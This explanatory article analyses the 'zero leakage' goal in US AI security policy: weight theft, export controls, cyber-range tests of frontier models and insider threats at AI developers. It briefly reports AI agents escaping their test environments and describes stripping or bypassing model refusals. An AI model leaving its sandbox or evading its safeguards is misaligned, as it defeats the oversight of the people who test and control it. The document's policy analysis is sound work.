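# The "zero leakage" goal in government AI security policy

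## What "zero leakage" means

In government policy on artificial intelligence (AI), zero leakage is the goal of preventing any protected AI capability or technology from reaching an unauthorised party, whether by theft, error, copying or disclosure. Most of the policy comes from the United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which build some of the most capable AI systems.

"Zero leakage" is shorthand for a goal that officials have described in softer terms. No published US law, order or memorandum is known to adopt it as a formal standard. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo defended a new export rule as a way to keep the most advanced AI "out of the hands of our foreign adversaries" while continuing to share the benefits with US partners.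 In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), President Joe Biden made it policy to protect American AI from foreign intelligence services "to maintain a lead in foundational capabilities". Zero leakage, read literally, is much stricter than anything either official committed the government to, because a single leak would violate it, whereas the US could keep its lead despite a few leaks.

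### What there is to protect

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Today's frontier models are mostly large language models, which write text and computer code on request and can carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Developers train a model by using thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts its training data well. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone who has the file containing them and enough hardware can run the model, retrain it and remove whatever refusals the developer built in. A thief can copy the file while the owner still has the original, and nobody can recall the copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, noted that in at least one case, and arguably two, one of the most capable models of its time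 had already leaked irreversibly.

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so there are no weights to protect. Developers of closed models sell access instead. A customer sends a request over the internet, through a chat window or an application programming interface (API, a channel that lets other software send requests). The model runs on computers the developer controls, and only the answer is sent back. The developer can monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut customers off, but it has none of these powers over a copy of the weights on someone else's machine.

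The last kind of asset is know-how. A later RAND report uses the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques, methods and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. An insight may fit on a page or in a researcher's memory, and it can be very valuable. According to RAND, the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. Two years would bring three halvings, so a laboratory that fell two years behind on insights and then obtained them all at once could match its earlier performance with roughly an eighth of the computing.

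Governments treat these things as sensitive partly because they fear misuse and partly because of rivalry with other states. In explaining its 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said malicious actors might use advanced models for chemical and biological weapons, offensive cyber operations and mass surveillance. The 2024 White House memorandum focused more on foreign states that would take the results of American research and use them for their own national security. A policy aimed at a handful of rival governments can look careless to someone worried about misuse, for whom every unauthorised person is a problem.

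### The US bodies and the path of policy

Four American bodies recur in this policy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is the government's main point of contact for the AI industry and tests models by agreement with their developers, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and defends the government's most sensitive networks. It says its AI Security Center also works with industry to defend American AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export office, decides which goods, software and technology need a licence to leave the country. President Donald Trump created the newest body, the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, 2026, under Jay Clayton,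 the director of national intelligence, MeriTalk reported. He gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee AI.

The policy has changed direction more than once. The White House's October 2024 memorandum listed the methods rivals had used to collect American science (research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders, cyber espionage) and introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for items that would make powerful AI substantially cheaper to recreate, obtain or use. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned part of that concern into an export control, a legal limit on sending something to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Companies would need permission to send the weights of certain closed models to a broad set of countries if training had taken 10^26 or more computational operations. The Trump administration took office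 a week later and replaced the rule with narrower restrictions directed at Chinese chips and at the diversion of American ones, according to Particle.news' *Trump Finalizes AI Chip Deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia*. For a time Washington did not intervene in AI security. According to Cybersecurity Dive, that changed after Anthropic released Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws, in April 2026. In June Trump ordered a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. The Super Intelligence Force followed in October. Late in the year, Washington added export controls against chip smuggling and against Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in third countries, according to Anews'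 *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

### The parts of a leak

A leak is a transfer of a protected asset to a recipient outside the group authorised to have it. Zero leakage holds over a period if no such transfer takes place. A government can move towards zero by stopping transfers, but it can also reduce the number of transfers that count as leaks by shortening the list of protected assets or enlarging the authorised groups. A claim of "no leaks" therefore means little until someone has said which assets were protected and who was authorised to have each one.

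Whether zero leakage is achievable depends partly on which assets it covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 rule exempted open-weight models, along with any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, however much computing its training had taken. Raimondo told reporters that the threshold would therefore rise by itself as the frontier moved, according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products*. A company anywhere, including China, could thus have taken a closed American model off the protected list by releasing the weights of a better one. This is odd but defensible, because there was little point in guarding a model when the world could already download a better one. If the list includes chips, zero is already out of reach. Anews reported that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told Congress in December 2026 of a belief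 that people are smuggling computers containing the company's chips.

The definition of "zero leakage" should also cover unauthorized access to a model. Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for general release and let a limited group of companies test it. Lowenkron and Anderson (2026) reported in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* that a few members of a private online forum gained use of the model without permission on the day the company announced this plan. A definition that counts only stolen weights would miss that failure. Stolen weights are still more serious, because Anthropic can close an account but cannot delete a stolen file.

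Who counts as authorised depends on who has the right to decide. A company chooses its customers, but a government may disagree with its choices. Anthropic wanted to open Mythos to roughly 70 companies and organisations. Lowenkron and Anderson reported that the White House objected, apparently because it feared that the extra users would take up computing power the government needed. Nobody in that dispute called the 70 a security risk, but it showed that the developer no longer settled the list alone. National lists can be just as contestable. Officials quoted by Nextgov on the 2025 rule named 18 partner countries and territories that would face no new restrictions on chips or frontier models. These included Germany but not Poland, although both belong to NATO.

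A leak can be partial. A thief may take part of a weights file, or an engineer may mention one of the ten tricks that make a training run work. Whether a partial leak counts depends on how the policy is worded, and under a strict reading of "zero" it does. Even with precise wording, leaks are hard to measure, because copying leaves the original in place and a developer may never learn of it. A company can therefore normally vouch only that it knows of no leaks, not that none have happened.

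A plain count treats all recipients alike, which is probably its greatest weakness as a guide to policy. The forum members who reached Mythos and a foreign intelligence service would each add one to the total, despite having very different means of using what they get. Frontier weights are of limited use to a person without the hardware to run them, while a state with large data centres could use them at once. "Zero leakage to China" and "zero leakage to anyone" are different aims with different trade-offs, and officials have mostly spoken of something close to the first. For instance, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* a fear among intelligence officials that China could steal the AI companies' work on the mathematics behind encryption.

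### Zero trust, chatbots and secret policy

Zero leakage is easily confused with zero trust, an established term in computer security. Zero trust is a way of designing networks so that the system checks every request afresh, even if the user or device is inside the building or logged in an hour ago. Jennifer Franks of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as "going beyond implicit trust" and recommended it as a baseline for securing AI systems, in MeriTalk's *GAO Official Warns AI Expands Risk Surface, Calls for Built-In Security*. Zero trust may help to achieve zero leakage, but it doesn't guarantee it. It works well against a stolen password but does very little about an authorized researcher who learns a method on the network and remembers it after changing jobs.

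Zero leakage concerns an AI company's own models and methods getting out, which is a different problem from sensitive government material going into an AI company. An example of the latter is Madhu Gottumukkala, the interim chief of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, uploading contracting documents marked "for official use only" to a public version of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Security alarms went off and the agency's parent department opened an internal review, which found nothing classified among the files, according to ITPro's *CISA's interim chief uploaded sensitive documents to a public version of ChatGPT*. People call this a leak, and in ordinary speech it is one, but banning chatbots from an agency's offices would not change the security of frontier weights.

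Secrecy about the policy is a separate matter. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that the White House declined to publish the framework for its voluntary model review and shared it only with selected companies. VandeHei adds that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models, and occasionally slows them, more than the public knows. Officials may have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a published list of worrying capabilities would show an adversary where to look. But withholding the framework does not by itself keep any model safe, and it makes leaks harder to define. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that, according to people the White House had briefed, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but defines neither expression clearly. Axios' *White House plans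 to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear who would qualify as a trusted partner, meaning an organisation that receives a model before or instead of general release. Outsiders therefore could not see P or G, in the notation above.

### Four cases at the edge

Suppose a rival laboratory, with no inside help, works out the same training method that an American company has kept secret. Nothing has leaked, but the secret has still lost its value. This is a realistic worry. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, as VandeHei reported. If two companies can make discoveries in the same sensitive area without each other's help, a laboratory abroad may be able to as well. Even perfect security would not reduce this risk. The case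 is harder to classify if the rival began work only after hearing that somebody had succeeded. Knowing that a problem has a solution saves years of doubt, and whether this counts as a leak depends on whether the fact of success was on the protected list.

Whether publishing a paper counts as a leak depends on who controls access to its methods. If the company alone decides, publication authorises everyone to have them, so no leak occurs. If the government has a say and regards the method as protected, the same paper is about the largest leak possible, because it gives the method to everyone at once. Practice in 2026 fell between these positions. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) distinguishes research on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods, which Anthropic published on November 30, from discoveries about deployed encryption that AI companies disclosed privately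 to the government. Publishing the first was not a leak under any publicly known rule at the time. An employee who posted the second online without permission would have caused a leak, even if the two looked much alike on the page, because access to those discoveries had already been restricted.

A permitted user can pass on a model's answers without leaking anything. A lawyer who pays for a chatbot and forwards its summary of a contract to a client has leaked nothing, since answers are meant to be used, and a definition that covered the lawyer would make every sale of access a violation. Passing on answers can count as leakage in two cases. In the first, the answer is a working method of attack on widely used software, which may itself be the capability that the rules protect. In the second, the collection of answers is large enough that a developer can train its own model on it and so acquire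 some of the original model's abilities, a practice called distillation, even if no single answer is sensitive. China's export controls on 23 AI technologies, proposed in October 2026, would not restrict users who pass on answers. They would cover the deployment of models abroad if the models contain restricted technology but would exclude access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Under this proposal, a model installed on a foreign company's servers could count as a controlled export, but answers sent to the same company through an API would not.

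The fourth case is a foreign citizen who works for an American company and uses a frontier model at the office with the employer's authorisation, but possibly without the state's. American export law can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even if it happens inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Much depends on what the employee receives. An engineer with a copy of the weights has the protected asset, while a salesperson who asks the model to tidy up a letter receives only the edited text. If access itself is protected, both need permission. This became a practical possibility in 2026, when the US government restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models. Such a rule would also affect people the government has tried hard to attract. In the same memorandum in which it promised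 to protect American AI from foreign intelligence, the White House declared it a national security priority to help highly skilled noncitizens enter the country and work there, and credited foreign-born scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs with a substantial part of the industry's success.

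## The harms the goal is meant to prevent

### Two kinds of unintended consequence

An unintended consequence is a result of an action that the person acting did not aim for. The classic treatment is the sociologist Robert Merton's "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action" (1936), which traces such results to several causes. These include ignorance, error and the "imperious immediacy of interest", in which people want one result so badly that they don't consider the others. Merton's term "unanticipated" is narrower than "unintended". An AI developer may expect thieves to try to steal its model, and even warn the public, without intending that they succeed.

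Zero leakage is meant to prevent one of two kinds of harm in AI security, the kind that follows from a leak. For example, a company might train a model to find software flaws so that its customers can repair them. If someone copies the weights, the copy could help a criminal break into a hospital's computer network.

The other kind of harm comes from the policy itself. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), testimony to a commission that advises Congress, Andrew Lohn pointed out that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos gave China a new reason to steal it, since nobody there could try the model. Restrictions can also change who competes. The Trump administration has considered several ways of discouraging American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, and a ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration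 battle to fight Chinese AI*. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, believes the leading closed laboratories want the government to eliminate this competition, in which case they would intend that result even though the government would not.

The case for zero leakage consists of four arguments about the harms of leaks, and a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Attackers could get ahead of defenders

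A leaked model might give attackers hacking ability before defenders have repaired their systems. The argument needs three premises:

1. Frontier models can break into well-defended networks with little or no human help.
2. Defenders who get such a model first can use it to find and repair weaknesses, but they need time.
3. Without a leak, attackers would have to wait long enough for a comparable model that defenders could make use of the delay.

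If all three are true, a leak exposes systems that their owners would otherwise have repaired.

The best evidence for the first premise comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 an early version of Mythos became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

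In December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), with results from a much harder range. Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The model starts with a network connection but no login details, and must recover a scrambled form of the password that controls the research division's Windows systems. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

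The set-up made the models' task somewhat easier. As Help Net Security also reported, automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team was watching them. A Windows feature that guards stored passwords was off, the software lacked recent patches, and a router error let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to reach. Even so, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh also warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The first premise therefore has strong experimental support for networks that no security team is watching. The claim that these models could get past a competent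 security team is still a forecast.

Real attacks have so far been less inventive. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers exploited known weaknesses, and AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent without giving them any ability that ordinary attackers lacked. The article gives no sign that they used stolen frontier weights. Attackers can evidently do a good deal of damage with the models they already have, so they have less need for a leak, but this also suggests that many defenders would cope badly with attacks that used better models.

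#### How long attackers would otherwise wait

Open-weight models give the best indication of the wait, because attackers can get them without stealing anything. Researchers measure the lag as the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, do this for hacking skills. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compares general ability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, used the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

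| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 tests | Hacking | Releases of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 tests | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of tasks | Open models as a group | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
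| Raschka | General | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

If these figures are right, a leak mostly gives attackers capabilities months before they would have had them anyway. The harm is the damage they can do in those months, rather than everything they could ever do with the model.

A few months can matter a lot when models improve quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and that newer models then beat that trend. At that rate, a thief who avoided a lag of four to seven months would get a model able to handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Progress is also uneven. On Zero Energy, one OpenAI model never succeeded, while its successors always did. An attacker who obtained one of those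 successors early would gain much more than the average rate of progress suggests.

The lag figures also show only how old a frontier score was when an open-weight model matched it, not when one will match today's best score. AISI cautioned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that closed models made in April. In July a joint British and American assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tests. Fakti reported that AISI thinks open-weight models may reach abilities comparable to those of the Astra models in 2027. There is good support for the claim that attackers would have to wait, but the length of the next wait is a forecast. If a model were stolen before release, the wait for an open-weight equivalent would be longer than the published lags,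 which are counted from the closed model's release.

#### Whether the wait is long enough

Lohn noted that people who find a software flaw usually give the vendor 90 days before they publish it. A four-month lag would cover that period and leave users about a month to install the fix, which is tight but useful.

But installing fixes is harder than writing them. Some systems cannot easily shut down or restart, and patches occasionally crash computers. Attackers can also study a new patch, work out which flaw it repairs and attack everyone who has not yet installed it. Lohn worried that an American lead in finding flaws could give adversaries many new tools this way. Some software maintainers have also stopped paying outsiders to report flaws because they cannot keep up with the reports, and AI companies hold backlogs of thousands of unfixed flaws.

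Those backlogs are themselves a tempting target, because a thief who steals one needs neither the model nor the hardware to run it. The same would be true of the mathematical weaknesses in encryption that AI companies found in 2026.

A few months' warning greatly helps a company that can patch its systems within hours, as the NCSC now recommends. It helps much less if a company has old equipment that can't be patched, which the NCSC advises taking offline, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The second premise therefore holds for only some defenders, and there is no good estimate of how many.

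### A rival state could save time and computing

The second argument is about competition between states, and mostly about China:

1. Stolen weights or insights would let a rival reach a given level of AI with less time or computing.
2. The rival does not already have them and would not soon find them by itself.
3. It has the chips, data and skilled staff to use them.
4. It wants what they offer enough to use them on a large scale.

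*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), gives an estimate that the computing needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months. The report does not estimate what any theft would be worth, but this figure allows a rough calculation of the computing saved. Suppose that a rival is exactly a year behind on insights and steals all of that year's at once. A year contains 12/8, or 1.5, halvings, so the computing the rival needs to match its earlier performance falls by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. It could therefore train an equally capable model with about 35% as many chips.

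Stealing a year's worth of insights would save a rival about five months, unless it also found more chips. A year of insights raises effective computing 2.8-fold, but frontier developers also keep buying more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. Together, these gains make effective computing grow about 14-fold a year. At that pace, a 2.8-fold gain takes a little under five months (the logarithm of 2.8 is about 39% of the logarithm of 14).

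Even this estimate may overstate the thief's gain. According to Lohn, Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the leading American ones. If their developers are also half a year behind on insights, the gain from stealing the missing ones falls to about 1.7-fold. The eight-month average also includes published ideas that nobody needed to steal, such as the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some insights give an advantage for only weeks while others might do so for years, and a thief who could tell them apart would take the longer-lasting ones. Progress since 2023 may also have been faster or slower than the historical rate. The first premise is therefore well supported in general, but the value of any particular theft is a guess.

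A rival that steals a model's weights has a working model at once, with no further research, but that model will become outdated. If the rival steals an insight instead, it still has to train a model, but it can apply the insight to every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. Anyone who had stolen it before publication could have made each later generation of models much more useful.

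The record of Chinese developers suggests that a rival can often find an insight by itself fairly quickly, though the time required is uncertain. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built models that competed with leading American ones on several tests while reportedly using about a tenth of the computing power. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute this at least partly to advances in method, including distillation. The case supports the first premise, since better methods made up for scarce hardware, but it weakens the second, because DeepSeek appears to have developed many of those methods itself.

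#### What the thief still needs

Anyone who steals a model's weights also needs the hardware to run them. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, but running the model takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Mozilla's recommended set-up lists 64 or more processors, as Tom's Hardware reported. These hardware requirements would stop most individuals, but not a large company or a state.

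Skilled staff are harder to replace. Lohn compared the problem to building the machines that make advanced chips, which is difficult even with stolen designs because it depends on engineers' decades of unwritten experience. Some of that protection may be weakening as companies write down more of their internal knowledge for AI systems to use, since thieves can copy written records. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of chips despite American controls. China therefore meets the third premise to a considerable extent, while most other states probably do not.

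The fourth premise is more doubtful than American debate tends to assume. In Lohn's view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, while China is trying to spread cheap, adequate ones as widely as possible. China blocks American AI services and, as of April 2026, had not bought the American chips that the US had recently cleared for sale to it. These choices suggest that its government is not desperate to reach the frontier. But Lohn also thought the motive for theft was growing, because the leading models had begun to offer a practical advantage in hacking.

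A country could gain from stealing a model even if it cares more about spreading its AI widely than about having the most advanced model. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argued that Chinese developers could steal an unreleased American model and use distillation to transfer its abilities to smaller, cheaper ones. They would avoid much of the cost of the original research and part of the effect of the chip controls, and could then undersell American companies. This is plausible, but it is a forecast, and the article offers no case of anyone having done it with stolen weights.

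### A stolen copy has no safeguards and no recall

The third argument is about the control that a developer loses over a copied model:

1. The safeguards on a closed model depend largely on the developer's control of access.
2. Whoever holds the weights can remove or ignore the rest.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. The safeguards prevent serious harm that attackers could not easily cause with some other model.

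The first three premises are the best supported in the case for zero leakage. Monitoring and bans do not reach a copy on someone else's machine, and a person with the weights can often undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. In AISI's tests of open-weight models, safeguards did little to hinder the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers asked again until it complied. The developers had chosen to release these models, but someone who stole a model's weights could get past its safeguards in the same way.

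AISI switched off the Astra models' safeguards against hacking for the Zero Energy test, so the results overstate what an ordinary customer could do with them. A thief who had the weights and had removed the models' refusals would be much closer to the test conditions.

The fourth premise is weaker. A stolen copy lasts forever, but its advantage over other models is temporary. If open-weight models catch up within four to seven months, a criminal will then be able to download a comparable model for free. An attacker with many targets and little money might even prefer the free model if it worked, because it could be cheaper to run. A long attempt on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, against an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

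A stolen model cannot be taken back, but most of the additional danger fades as the rest of the field catches up. There are two exceptions. Attackers may do lasting damage in the meantime, for instance by getting into a network and staying there after its owner has patched the original flaw. Open-weight developers might also stop catching up or stop releasing their strongest models, in which case a stolen copy could remain the most dangerous model outside any developer's control for years. Nobody yet knows how likely this is.

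### Fear of theft may make everyone hurry

The last argument does not require a leak to happen at all. It says that the fear of one is already harmful:

1. Developers and officials fear that a rival will steal what they have.
2. The fear leads them to shorten testing and other safety work.
3. Shorter testing makes accidents and misuse more likely.
4. Better protection against theft would reduce the fear, and with it the hurry.

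For example, a developer might be six months ahead of its nearest rival and want to spend three months testing a new model. With good security, it can run the tests and still release three months ahead. But if it expects the rival to steal the model during testing, it may lose its entire lead by waiting, and its managers will be tempted to release at once.

Fear of theft is easy to document. The Cipher Brief called the American lead narrow and urged the government to act immediately to protect unreleased models. It is much harder to show that this fear shortens safety work. Lohn warned of pressure to skimp on safety and reliability checks, but was discussing organisations that use AI to write software quickly, and did not blame fear of spies. Ordinary competition is enough to explain much of the haste, since a company whose customers can switch to another supplier next month has reason to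 hurry even if nobody can steal its models. The third premise, that less testing adds risk, is reasonable on general grounds because skipping tests can leave faults undetected, but how much risk a few lost weeks would add depends on the model and the tests.

The fourth premise could even be backwards. Better security hides a developer's progress from its rivals, who may then overestimate that progress and speed up in response. It also makes espionage more valuable, as withholding Mythos did. Security might calm the developer that has it while alarming everyone else, and we can only forecast which effect would be larger. If China is competing more for reach than for the most advanced models, some of the American hurry comes from misjudging China, and better security would do little to correct that.

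## The attack surface of an AI developer

An AI developer's attack surface is all the points at which an attacker could enter its systems or take something out of them, and it partly determines how easily someone could steal from the developer. For a company that builds frontier models, these points range from the back of a meeting-room television to the website its customers use.

### Defining and measuring an attack surface

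The usual definition of an attack surface, from the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the set of points on the boundary of a system or its environment where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. Extraction matters most for zero leakage, because shutting down a data centre, however disruptive, leaks nothing. A point belongs to the surface even if it has no known flaw, because an attacker can still try it.

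An attack vector is a way of using a point on the attack surface. For example, guessing a password and tricking an employee into revealing it are two vectors that use the same point, a login page.

Michael Howard introduced the idea informally while working on the security of Microsoft's Windows. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, then proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" instead of the bugs in its code or the reports of its weaknesses. Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing of Carnegie Mellon University developed this into a formal measure, which Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, applied to two mail servers and two file-transfer programs. The measure covers three kinds of resource:

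- methods, the parts of a program that receive data from outside (entry points) or send data out (exit points);
- channels, the connections through which an outsider reaches the program;
- data items, such as files that both the program and an outsider can use.

Each resource gets one score for the damage an attacker could do with it and another for the effort of gaining the access it requires. Its contribution to the attack surface is the damage score divided by the effort score. For instance, a method that runs with full control of the machine scores high on damage, and one that only an administrator can reach scores high on effort. The measure consists of three totals of these contributions, one for each kind of resource.

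Suppose that a company runs a small model service with four methods, two channels and one shared file. The scores below are invented.

| Resource | Kind | Damage | Effort | Damage ÷ effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a customer's request | Method | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Maintenance login for engineers | Method | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Old command for downloading logs | Method | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Forgotten test command with no password | Method | 8 | 1 | 8 |
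| Public web connection | Channel | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Maintenance connection | Channel | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Shared settings file | Data item | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |

The methods add up to 15, the channels to 4 and the data items to 1.5, so the attack surface is (15, 4, 1.5). When the company closes two entry points, the log download and the test command, the surface becomes (4, 4, 1.5). The number of methods has halved, but their weighted total has fallen by 73%, because those two allowed the most damage for the least effort. Closing the other two instead would also have halved the number, but would have lowered the total only to 11. Manadhata and colleagues call a plain count misleading for this reason.

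The totals depend on scores that somebody has to choose. If the test command had an effort score of 4 instead of 1, the methods would have started at 9, and closing the same two would have cut the total by 56%. The company would still have been right to close them. The measure works best for comparing two versions of one system or two systems that do the same job. It shows only how easily an attacker could use a program's flaws and how much damage would follow, not how many flaws the program has.

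To check the approach, Manadhata and colleagues surveyed 20 expert system administrators and analysed two years of Microsoft's security bulletins. This is reasonable support for using the measure on ordinary servers, but little support for using it on a company with offices, suppliers and thousands of conversations a day, where nobody could list all the entry points, let alone score them. For an AI developer, the measure is mainly useful as a habit of asking how much damage each entry point allows and how much effort an attacker needs to use it.

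### From the data centre to the public service

A frontier model is rarely in just one place. RAND's report on securing weights (2024) considers five settings in which a developer must protect them: training, research, use by its own staff, the public API, and copies that another organisation runs on its own machines. The people, buildings and suppliers around these settings add to the attack surface.

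**Data centres and chips.** A thief who reaches the machines that store the weights could take the whole model. Frontier weights can take up terabytes, which RAND argues makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. If the developer rents its computers, the attack surface includes the cloud company's guards and maintenance staff. It also includes the equipment's delivery route. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls on the US government to map the shipping and handling of AI hardware to find places where someone might tamper with it. Machines can also give away information through side channels, which are unintended signals such as electromagnetic emissions. Manadhata and colleagues left side channels out of their measure, so a data centre could score well and still have this weakness.

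A leading AI company's code can run to billions of lines, according to Nevo, and much of the software it relies on comes from outside suppliers. An attacker who slips malicious code into a widely used component may get into every company that installs it. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated attacks through software suppliers as highly feasible for every class of attacker, because so much AI development depends on open-source code. They thought tampering with hardware was much harder for amateurs and lone professionals, who lack physical access and contacts at manufacturers.

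**Research clusters** are the groups of computers on which staff run experiments. They are hard to lock down because researchers need to alter models and look inside them, while a customer needs only the answers. But most work with a model does not require free access to the weights file, as RAND points out, and a developer can make researchers access the weights through software that resists copying.

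Methods are harder to confine than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a training recipe that exists in code, in internal documentation and in its developers' heads. A thief could steal the code or the documentation, or get a developer to talk. One of the company's own AI tools, such as a coding assistant with broad access to its code, might also reveal details of a restricted project to an employee who should not see them. In several cases in 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) left the environments in which developers were testing them.

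#### Staff and offices

For algorithmic insights, this layer most worried the experts in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study. An employee can accidentally reveal a method at a conference or a party. People also work at home and while travelling, where a stranger may see the screen, and they take what they know with them when they leave the company.

A criminal case from October 2026 involves a much more deliberate attempt. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on about September 30, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had concealed it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier. On October 9 the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer since July 2025, and prosecutors charged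 him with intercepting spoken communications or trying to. Meetings in the room, which Alfozan was not authorized to join, often covered confidential research, product plans and the company's dealings with government.

Prosecutors also allege that he prepared for more than one recording. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports that, according to the complaint, he used a productivity tool to ask about meeting rooms, their calendars and where executives met. Security staff later found his identification and a similar recorder in an unattended bag.

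The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no security camera when the recorder was placed there. If the allegations are true, the employee had little to overcome, since he already worked for the company. OpenAI told reporters it had no indication that he improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data. The danger was to plans and know-how, which even perfect security for the weights would not have protected.

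The purpose of the recorder remains in dispute. The complaint does not allege spying, according to The Standard's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*. In a later filing, prosecutors argued that the conduct was criminal whether Alfozan wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects or both. They said a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit him for an AI initiative, Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, cited the case when warning about espionage but did not call it state-sponsored, Asianet Newsable reported.

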